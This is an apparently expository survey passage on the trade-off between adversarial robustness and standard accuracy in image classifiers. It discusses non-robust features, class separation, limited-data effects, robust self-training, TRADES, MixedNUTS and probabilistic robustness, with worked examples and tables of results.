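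To find out whether a network can learn to classify from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They picked a target class for each training image, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to the target class, and gave it that label. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these images in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified images with correct labels. Their second dataset, Restricted ImageNet, groups some of the ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

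| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row gives the strongest evidence, because a network that relied on what people see would call every test dog a cat if every training dog were labelled "cat". The networks still scored 43.7%, so the alterations must have contained information that also predicts the labels of ordinary photographs.

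In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They used the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, whose values feed directly into the final decision. For each training image, they picked a different image at random and adjusted its pixels until its values in that layer matched those of the original. The new images kept the features the robust network uses, and anything left over from the starting image had no connection to the original's label. Networks trained on the new images in the ordinary way were fairly accurate on the original test images and also had some robustness. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, networks trained on them had good standard accuracy but almost no robustness.

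Non-robust features would also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, since different networks can learn the same features. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the altered images with fixed targets, then trained five kinds of network on them. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the kinds that had learned best from these images.

They analyse two Gaussian classes to show what robust training does to such features. If the noise is small in some direction, even a small difference between the class means in that direction is strong evidence, but an ℓ2 adversary can easily cancel it. Robust training learns the correct means but behaves as if the noise were larger, replacing each variance v by

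$$\frac v2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac v\lambda+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ goes to zero with the budget. With 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19, while a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier's weight in a direction is the difference in means divided by the variance, so the weight falls by a factor of about 14 in the low-noise direction and hardly changes in the other.

Robust networks seem to give up fine texture, among other information, when they classify photographs. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ordinary training and with adversarial training. Standard accuracy was 75.84% with ordinary training and 71.52% with adversarial training. But the robust network did better on pictures restyled to change their textures and keep their outlines, scoring 11.08% against the ordinary network's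 6.90%. It also did better after repeated median filtering, which removes faint edges and keeps strong ones.

### Replies to the feature account

Ilyas and colleagues discuss several published replies in their paper. In one, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network cannot learn to classify. Some adversarial examples therefore do not depend on useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but answer that networks will stay vulnerable as long as useful non-robust features exist and nothing discourages their use.

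Gabriel Goh pointed out that altering an image towards a random target class may slightly change its robust features too. He measured the test accuracy a classifier could gain from this leakage and found that it was small. Leakage cannot explain the results with fixed targets, because the robust features in those images point to the wrong class. In another reply, Goh showed that a feature can meet the formal definition merely by combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that networks trained on such combinations would not have classified the test images correctly.

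Non-robust features may also be more recognisable to people than their name suggests. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical analysis, describes experiments in which people guessed the labels that computers had assigned to adversarial images. For most of the images, they guessed correctly well above chance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully apart. The cause would then lie in the network rather than in the data.

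Even if the feature account is right, it does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which ordinary training learns a fragile classifier even though another classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. The two goals conflict only if the robust features leave some labels undetermined, as the strong feature does for 5% of examples in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

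### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that there is no reason to expect such a conflict in image data. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. If the smallest of these distances exceeds 2ε, perturbations of at most ε cannot make images from two classes identical.

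| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Budget ε in their experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The measurements for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images. The budgets for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet are about a third of the usual ones, but the distances are also more than twice the usual budgets.

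They then prove that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible example. If an adversary moves an example by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, the measured distance would give r = 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

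The classifier in this proof is defined using every image that could occur, but a learner has only a sample. A test image can be far from every training image of another class and still be further from those of its own class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers all possible images, while they measured only those in the datasets. They expect close pairs of images from different classes to be too rare to matter in the test sets.

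The measurements are also a weaker test than they seem, because an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 requires only one of 3,072 pixel values to differ that much. Tsipras and colleagues' data would pass the same test. In the example with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.108, a simple calculation shows that in a sample of 50,000, every two points from different classes would almost certainly be at least 2 apart, about 18 times ε. Yet no classifier for these data is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues correctly object that the model's classes overlap, because Gaussian noise is unbounded, but we cannot tell from distances within a finite sample whether real classes overlap in the same way.

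Yang and colleagues' training results give more direct evidence about CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images, far higher than on the test images, as in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment. The network could therefore classify the images it had seen accurately and robustly, but it generalised poorly. Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

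| Dataset and training method | Standard accuracy, without and with dropout | Robust accuracy, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PGD training | 91.68% → 93.05% | 54.17% → 57.90% |
| SVHN, TRADES | 91.83% → 93.46% | 58.12% → 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.46% → 84.69% | 48.58% → 52.32% |

Both accuracies improved in three of the four cases, so part of the loss in accuracy came from the training method. But an ordinary network reached 96.66% on SVHN and 93.87% on CIFAR-10 with dropout, and the robust networks remained well below those figures.

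A robust classifier can also exist but take an unrealistic number of examples to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this with a family of distributions in which the sign of the last input value always gives the label. A learner can easily find that rule, but an adversary can reverse the sign. The other input values also determine the label, through an unknown rule that can assign either label to each corner of a high-dimensional cube. A classifier that uses this rule is perfectly robust, but a learner would have to see most of the corners to discover it. Li and colleagues make the same point about network size with the grid construction described earlier.

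### Whether the definition of robust error creates the conflict

The usual robust error assumes that the correct answer is the same throughout the perturbation set. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this assumption is a major source of the conflict. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of each label and q(y|x) for the model's. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, adversarial training minimises

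$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

where B(x) contains every input within the budget of x. The model must match the label probabilities at x everywhere in B(x), even where the true probabilities differ. As a result, the true probabilities are generally not the best solution.

For example, suppose the input is a single evenly distributed number, the adversary can move it by up to 1, and the probability of the positive class jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 at zero. A model that outputs the true probabilities has a worst-case loss of 1.76 at every point within 1 of the jump, because the adversary can move the point to the other side. A model that outputs 0.5 from −1 to 1, and the true probabilities elsewhere, has a worst-case loss of 0.37 at each affected point. Twice as many points are affected, but the total loss is still less than half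 as large. Minimising this loss therefore favours a blurred boundary over the correct one.

Pang and colleagues propose a self-consistent robust error, SCORE, which compares the model at x′ with the true probabilities at x′:

$$\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big]$$

The true probabilities now give an error of zero, so the most accurate model is also the most robust. Nobody knows the true probabilities at altered images, so SCORE cannot be minimised directly. But if a proper distance replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the triangle inequality gives

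$$|R_{\text{usual}}-C|\;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}}\;\le\; R_{\text{usual}}+C$$

where C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering the usual error at first lowers SCORE as well. Once the usual error falls below C, lowering it further forces the minimum possible SCORE up. In a one-dimensional demonstration with C ≈ 0.12, SCORE began to rise after about 100 training steps. Pang and colleagues suggest this as a possible, but not conclusive, explanation for robust overfitting.

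In practice, their method trains on the usual objective with squared error instead of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They report that this change of loss improved existing methods under AutoAttack and reached the top ranks of RobustBench among models trained with one million generated images. They still measured robustness in the usual way.

How much the definition matters depends on C. If Yang and colleagues are right that classes lie much further apart than the budget, no change within the budget alters the correct label. Then C is zero, the two definitions agree, and the loss of accuracy must have another cause. But the definitions differ for the few attacked CIFAR-10 images, described earlier, that no longer fit their labels.

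In Tsipras and colleagues' model, SCORE would remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness by no longer counting the attack as a success. After the attack, the weak features together are strong evidence for the opposite label, so the classifier that follows them gives the most probable answer for the altered input. Discounting the attack is reasonable if it has changed what the input is, but not if the altered picture still shows a dog and the classifier now calls it a cat.

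*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) considers a stricter definition of robustness, which requires the classifier to be both consistent and correct at every input in the neighbourhood. No classifier can meet this definition where the true label changes within the perturbation budget.

### How far a robust decision boundary moves

In the October preprint *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) analyse how far apart the decision boundaries of an accurate and a robust classifier are if the two must differ. They consider two classes and let the learner choose any classifier. Within a bounded part of the input space, they compare the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class with the region that the most robust classifier assigns to it. They measure the difference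 by the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that any point of either region lies from the other region.

They prove that this distance is at most of order ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most of order √ε if it may have corners. They assume that the class densities are continuous, that at least one of them is positive everywhere, and that the difference between them grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

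In one dimension, a short calculation shows where the order ε comes from. Suppose that the classifier assigns every input above a threshold t to class 1, and let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities of the two classes. Under attack, it makes mistakes on class 0 above t − ε and on class 1 below t + ε. The best threshold balances the two:

$$\rho_0(t-\varepsilon)=\rho_1(t+\varepsilon)$$

Without an adversary, the two class densities, ρ₀ and ρ₁, are equal at the best threshold. If ρ₁ rises there with slope 2 and ρ₀ falls with slope 1, the robust threshold for attacks of size ε is about ε/3 lower. If the slopes are equal and opposite, the threshold does not move. In more dimensions, the boundary's curvature also matters, because an attack can reach a larger band on the outside of a curve than on the inside. The boundary can move further at corners because their curvature has no limit.

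This result bounds the distance between decision regions, not the difference in test accuracy. How much a small shift reduces accuracy depends on how many inputs lie near the boundary, and in high dimensions nearly all of them can. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, moving every weak feature by about η, or half of ε, takes a typical input to the Bayes boundary, so a shift of order ε could change the label of almost any input. The theorem also does not cover their model, because the model's strong feature takes only two values and so has no continuous density.

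Morris and colleagues contrast their work with earlier results in which accuracy and robustness conflict because the available classifiers are too simple. Nakkiran, for instance, found a problem on which every linear classifier with a low standard error has a high robust error, and concluded that robustness requires more complex classifiers. The proof of Tsipras and colleagues' theorem covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe the theorem as another result about linear classifiers.

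The new bound improves greatly on an earlier one of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which is almost exactly 1 for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) at the usual perturbation size of ε = 8/255. But for smooth boundaries, the new bound's constant typically still grows in proportion to d. With these values, d·ε is about 96, and no two images can be more than 1 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

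Morris and colleagues also prove a version for classifiers fitted to a finite sample, which requires enough examples to fill the input space densely. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs about ε^(−3d/2) examples for boundaries with corners and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for smooth ones. With only ten input values (d = 10) and ε = 0.1, these come to about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples.

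## How limited data reduce accuracy, and what recovers it

Robust training can raise the error on ordinary inputs even when the model can represent a predictor that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. The extra error in their setting comes from having too few examples, so more data can remove it, whereas no amount of data would help in Tsipras and colleagues' model.

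They argue that photographs are closer to their setting. People recognise slightly altered photographs, so an accurate and robust classifier must exist, and deep networks are flexible enough to fit almost any labels. Adversarially trained networks also lose accuracy mainly on new images, not on their training images.

### A correct example that makes the estimate worse

Suppose each input x has three values and the target is exactly θ*·x, with true weights θ* = (1, 0, 1). The input values are uncorrelated, and the averages of their squares are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 4 and λ₃. Standard error here means the average squared error on ordinary inputs, so a mistake in the second weight counts four times as much as an equal mistake in the first. The learner has fewer examples than weights, and it chooses the shortest weight vector that fits every example exactly.

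1. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. It determines the third weight and leaves the first two at (0, 0).
2. The first weight is wrong by 1 and the second is correct, so the standard error is 1 × 1² = 1.
3. Now add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the shortest such pair is (½, ½).
4. Both weights are now wrong by ½, so the standard error is 1 × ¼ + 4 × ¼ = 1.25.

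The new example halves the mistake in the first weight but creates one in the second, where a mistake of the same size adds more to the error. With these true weights, the error rises whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

The same thing happens with arbitrarily small perturbations. Moving any input by t in the direction (1, 1, −1) leaves the true target unchanged, because the changes in the first and third values cancel, so the true weights are perfectly robust to these moves. If robust training requires the outputs for (t, t, 1 − t) and (0, 0, 1) to be equal, the first two weights must again sum to 1, however small t is. The learner again chooses (½, ½), and the standard error is 1.25.

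### When added examples are safe

Raghunathan and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in standard error. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the input values, which in the example has λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where v is the part of θ* that only the added examples reveal, and w is the part that remains unknown. The first term is the benefit of learning v, and it is never negative. The second can be negative, because learning v may increase the cost of not knowing w. In the example, v = (½, ½) and w = (½, −½) in the first two weights. The terms are 1.25 and −1.5, so the error rises by 0.25.

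Any one of three conditions guarantees that the added examples don't raise the standard error:

- Mistakes in all directions are equally expensive (Σ is the identity matrix). With λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, adding (1, 1, 0) would lower the error from 1 to 0.5.
- The original and added examples together determine every weight, so w is zero.
- The only added example points along an eigenvector of Σ, a direction in which mistakes do not interact with mistakes in other directions. Adding (1, 0, 0) would remove the error completely, and adding (0, 1, 0) would leave it at 1.

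A large increase also requires the true weight vector to be longer than the one ordinary training produces, which means the true function must be more complex than the one learned from a small training set.

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an earlier workshop paper by the same group, illustrates this with a staircase. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, a few lie slightly to either side, and the correct output is the nearest whole number plus noise. The learner fits smooth curves. With 40 examples, ordinary training fits a nearly straight line, which is almost right for the common inputs. Robust training has to make the curve flat around each example, which produces steps that extrapolate badly to whole numbers missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, the sample covers all the steps, and the robust curve has lower error than the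 ordinary one.

The learning problem is convex, so poor optimisation cannot explain the difference. Randomly perturbing the training examples causes a similar loss of accuracy. But if the true function is flat, robust training helps at every sample size, because it makes the fitted curve less sensitive to noise.

### Training-set size in experiments

Two groups' findings seem to conflict on how the number of training images changes the effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised standard accuracy when there were few images and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found in 2019 that the drop in standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew.

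| Experiment | Dataset | Budget | Training images | Effect on standard accuracy as data grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ2: 1.5 | subsets up to the full set | clear gain turns into a loss |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2: 0.314 | subsets up to the full set | small gain turns into a loss |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2: 1 | subsets up to the full set | small gain turns into a loss |
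| Raghunathan and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞: 1/255 to 4/255 | 1,250 to 50,000 | loss shrinks |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | MNIST | ℓ∞: 0.3 | 120 to 60,000 | gain shrinks towards zero |

The ℓ2 budgets are Tsipras and colleagues' default settings. They report similar curves for ℓ∞ budgets.

Tsipras et al. and Raghunathan et al. both found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy on small MNIST subsets. On the full dataset with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Tsipras et al. saw standard accuracy fall from 99.31% to 97.37%, but Raghunathan et al. saw no drop. Raghunathan et al. attribute the difference to incomplete training. When they initialised the network differently, adversarial training converged faster and the drop in accuracy disappeared, while ordinary training was unaffected.

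The CIFAR-10 results may describe different parts of one curve, in which adversarial training helps accuracy a little with about a hundred images, hurts it most with somewhat more, and hurts it less as the training set grows further. Raghunathan and colleagues mention that with only 100 images, the robust model was sometimes slightly more accurate than the ordinary one, though they left such small sets out of their plots because accuracy was very low. The two groups also used different networks and norms. Changing every pixel value by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.87, nearly three times Tsipras and colleagues' budget.

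Raghunathan and colleagues extrapolate that enough data would close the gap on CIFAR-10. Their plots support this only weakly, because both models make fewer errors as data are added, so the gap would probably shrink even if the robust model always made, say, twice as many. They also tested perturbations only up to half the usual budget of 8/255. The results with generated images described earlier suggest that more data also narrows the gap at the full budget, although the recipes with the smallest accuracy losses also used better generators and longer training.

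### Models in which more data widen the gap

In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) study two Gaussian classes in which each input value has mean μ or −μ, depending on the class, and noise σ. The loss, −y w·x, falls as the score for the correct class rises, and each weight must lie between −W and W.

With this loss, each weight depends only on a, the average of label times input value over the n training examples. Ordinary training sets the weight to W if a is positive and to −W if it is negative. Robust training maximises w·a − ε|w| for each weight w, so it gives the same weight if a lies outside the range from −ε to ε, and zero otherwise. With few examples, a is so noisy that it usually falls outside this range, and the two methods mostly give the same weights. With more examples, a settles near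 μ, so robust training discards the feature if ε exceeds μ.

The expected difference between the two scores on new, unmodified inputs is, for each input value,

$$W\mu\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table evaluates it for W = μ = 1 and σ = 2.

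| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 64 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 1,600 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Chen and colleagues prove that the gap follows this pattern. When ε is below μ, the gap grows at least until n reaches 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ))·(σ/μ)², and eventually shrinks to zero. This threshold goes to infinity as ε approaches μ. When ε is above μ, the gap grows with every additional example. Their published limit for this case is 2Wμ per input value, twice the value in the table. But a gap that large would require a robust weight of −W, which has a higher robust loss than a weight of zero.

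Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, use the same setting to ask whether more data can raise the robust model's own loss on unmodified inputs. They describe three cases. The loss always falls when ε is small, and eventually rises when ε is at least μ. When ε is just below μ, it falls, rises and then falls again. This last result does not follow from their definitions. For each input value, the robust model's expected score is

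$$W\mu\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{(\mu+\varepsilon)\sqrt n}{\sigma}\right)-1\right]$$

and for every ε below μ, both Φ terms increase with n, so the loss can only fall. Both this discrepancy and the factor of two would arise if the calculations gave a weight its full size and the wrong sign where the best value is zero. For ε above μ, the formula confirms that the loss eventually rises.

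Min and colleagues also construct a model in which error is the fraction of points misclassified. Inputs lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ, and a step-shaped boundary separates the classes. Without any data, the simplest boundary is a flat line at height zero, which classifies every point correctly. If ε exceeds 2μ, protecting one sampled point pushes the boundary past the other point in its column, so the classifier gets that other point wrong. With 100 columns, the expected standard error is about 5% after ten examples and 32% after a hundred, and it approaches 50% as the number of examples grows.

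In both models, adding data hurts indefinitely only when the adversary can move an input past the midpoint between the classes, and such perturbations can change the correct label. The Gaussian result also concerns the size of the score rather than the number of mistakes, and a classifier that discards some features can score much lower and still label almost every input correctly. These models make it plausible that the accuracy gap grows before it shrinks, but they are weak evidence that more images would widen it for networks at the usual perturbation budgets.

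### Why robust self-training can remove the loss

Robust self-training labels additional inputs with an ordinary model and then trains a robust model on them. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that this removes the conflict in noise-free linear regression if the supply of unlabelled inputs is unlimited. Their version considers all weight vectors that fit the labelled examples exactly and give the same output under every permitted perturbation. From these, it chooses the one whose outputs on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of the ordinary model:

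$$\min_{\theta}\;(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\theta)$$

The requirements are linear equations, and the true weights θ* satisfy all of them. The minimisation therefore projects the ordinary weights onto a flat set that contains θ*, using the same weighting of mistakes as the standard error. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})=L(\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})+(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}-\hat\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

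where L is the standard error and θ̂_rst is the result of robust self-training. The last term is never negative, so the standard error cannot rise. The robust error equals the standard error, since permitted perturbations do not change the output.

In the three-dimensional example, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the method minimises θ₁² + 4θ₂². The solution is (0.8, 0.2), with a standard error of 0.04 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.2, compared with 1 for ordinary training and 1.25 for plain robust training. Unlabelled inputs help because they show how much a mistake in each weight adds to the standard error. The method can then put most of the required change into the first weight, where a mistake adds less.

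Raghunathan and colleagues also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and a budget of 8/255, using a 20-step attack.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary self-training, same unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
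| TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| Penalty for changed outputs only, same unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |

Robust self-training improved both accuracies by between 4 and 13 points. The pseudo-labels matter, because the last row shows no improvement in standard accuracy when training used unlabelled images only to keep the outputs stable. But the better of the two self-trained robust models was still 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary model trained on the same images, so networks at this budget did not achieve the complete recovery described by the theorem. At smaller budgets, robust self-training did better than ordinary training on the labelled images alone, regardless of how many there were. It improved standard accuracy about three times as much with few labelled images as with many.

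Self-training also helped where robust training had not lowered standard accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues let the adversary rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by up to about a tenth of their width. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% standard and 73.9% robust accuracy, and adding self-training raised these to 95.8% and 75.1%.

### TRADES and its weight

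The TRADES loss, which several of the methods described so far use, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide robust error into two parts:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error counts the inputs that the classifier gets wrong only under attack. Zhang and colleagues replace both parts with a smooth upper bound. Let f be the score of a two-class classifier, whose sign gives the predicted class, and let φ be a decreasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. Then

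$$\text{robust error}-R^*\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*\big)+\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in B(x)}\varphi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here B(x) is the set of inputs within the adversary's budget of x, R* is the lowest possible standard error, R_φ is the average loss φ on unmodified inputs, and R_φ* is its lowest possible value. The function ψ converts a difference in loss into a difference in error rate, and for the hinge loss it leaves the difference unchanged. The last term is at least as large as the boundary error. If the adversary can reach the decision boundary from x, some x′ in B(x) has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. The product f(x)f(x′) is then at most zero, so the term is at least 1 for that x.

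Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this form holds for every distribution. They train the model by minimising the loss on the original inputs plus the bound's second term. For several classes, this term becomes β times the largest change in the model's output under attack, with β = 1/λ. The search for that change has to start from a slightly altered image, because at the original image both the change and its gradient are zero.

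The weight β determines how much standard accuracy the model loses. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β increases robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy, but the gain for each point lost steadily shrinks. Between β values of 0.1 and 1, robust accuracy rises by about four points for each point of standard accuracy lost, but between 3 and 5 it rises by less than half a point. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered standard accuracy by only 0.25 points and added 4.6 points of robust accuracy.

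At a fixed weight, TRADES also appeared to improve both standard and robust accuracy over plain PGD training. A larger network trained with β = 1 reached 88.64% standard and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack. This advantage is uncertain, because later work found that early stopping alone accounted for much of the improvement credited to TRADES.

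### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

A developer who already has an accurate model and a robust one can combine their outputs without retraining either. For each class i, the mixed classifier computes

$$(1-\alpha)\,q_i(x)+\alpha\,p_i(x),\qquad \tfrac12\le\alpha\le 1$$

where q_i is the ordinary model's probability for the class and p_i is the robust model's. It then chooses the class with the highest total. Suppose that under every permitted perturbation the robust model gives the correct class at least m more probability than any other class. The ordinary model can reduce the correct class's lead by at most 1 − α, so the mixture stays correct if

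$$m\ge\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that robust models usually have much larger confidence margins when they are right, even under attack, than when they are wrong on unmodified images. A mixture of a robust model and an ordinary one can therefore rely on the robust model when that model is confident and on the ordinary model otherwise.

For example, let α = 0.8 and let the ordinary model put all its probability on one class. For an unmodified picture of a dog, the robust model wrongly gives "cat" a probability of 0.45 and "dog" 0.35. The ordinary model correctly predicts "dog", so the combined probabilities are 0.48 for "dog" and 0.36 for "cat". For an attacked picture of a cat, the ordinary model wrongly predicts "dog", but the robust model gives "cat" 0.70 and "dog" 0.15. The combined probabilities are then 0.56 for "cat" and 0.32 for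 "dog".

MixedNUTS increases the difference between confident and unconfident predictions. It gives all of the ordinary model's probability to its preferred class, because ordinary models are often extremely confident when an attack fools them. It rescales the robust model's output scores to mean zero and variance one for each image, and applies

$$s\cdot|u|^{p}\cdot\operatorname{sign}(u),\qquad u=\text{GELU}(z+c)$$

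to each rescaled score z. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive scores almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero, and the power p then stretches the larger scores relative to the smaller ones. A class that stands out gains probability, while two competing classes end up closer together. The robust model's own choice hardly ever changes.

Bai and colleagues choose the three constants s, p and c, together with α, in the following way.

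1. Attack the robust model on a small set of images, and record its scores on those it still classifies correctly. Also record its scores on the unmodified images it gets wrong.
2. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, find the margin that a chosen share of the correctly classified attacked images exceed. Setting (1 − α)/α equal to this margin determines α.
3. Select the combination for which the fewest mistakes on unmodified images exceed the same margin, since those are the mistakes that the ordinary model cannot correct.

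The attack took about an hour for 1,000 CIFAR-100 images on one graphics processor, and the search took less than ten seconds on a laptop.

On CIFAR-100, the mixture had 7.86 points more standard accuracy than the best single robust model and 0.87 points less robust accuracy. It still trades robust accuracy for standard accuracy, but it gained about nine points of standard accuracy for each point of robust accuracy lost. Lowering β from 5 to 3 in TRADES gained only about two points for each point lost in the ResNet-18 experiment on CIFAR-10. Developers can also adjust α after training.

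The mixture runs two networks for every image. It is also harder to evaluate, because giving all the probability to one class removes the ordinary model's gradient and can make a standard attack fail. Bai and colleagues therefore tested it with AutoAttack and with stronger attacks adapted to the mixture. Since the method needs only the outputs of a trained robust model, it can use newer robust models, including those trained with the 2026 method that aligns a classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model.

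### Correctness on most perturbations

Another way to reduce the loss is to ask for less. Probabilistic robustness requires a classifier to be correct on most perturbations in the perturbation set, for instance 99% of them, instead of all. For a tolerated share ρ, the condition is

$$\Pr_{\delta\sim\Delta}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]\ge 1-\rho$$

where δ is drawn at random from the perturbation set Δ, usually uniformly. Checking it requires random samples instead of a search for the worst case.

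This condition can be much easier to meet, as Tsipras and colleagues' model shows. In the example with 3,072 weak features, the classifier that used only their average was accurate but had almost no robust accuracy, because an adversary can shift that average by the full budget of 0.108. A uniformly random perturbation typically shifts it by only about 0.001, because the changes to different features mostly cancel. For 99.78% of inputs, the classifier is therefore correct on at least 99% of these perturbations, so by this measure it is both accurate and robust.

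An attacker can still fool the classifier under the relaxed requirement. For a typical input in this example, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random values, implies that fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁶ perturbations cause a mistake. No feasible number of random samples would find one, but an attacker who knows the weights can construct one immediately. Relaxing the requirement therefore improves the reported figures without bringing the classifier closer to achieving both standard and robust accuracy. The relaxed requirement makes sense for random disturbances such as sensor noise, which nobody selects to cause mistakes.

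Random and worst-case perturbations differ less for rotations and shifts, because rotations and shifts can be combined in far fewer ways. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on random transformations instead of the worst of ten, standard accuracy rose only from 95.0% to 95.1%, while accuracy under the worst transformation fell from 73.9% to 67.7%.

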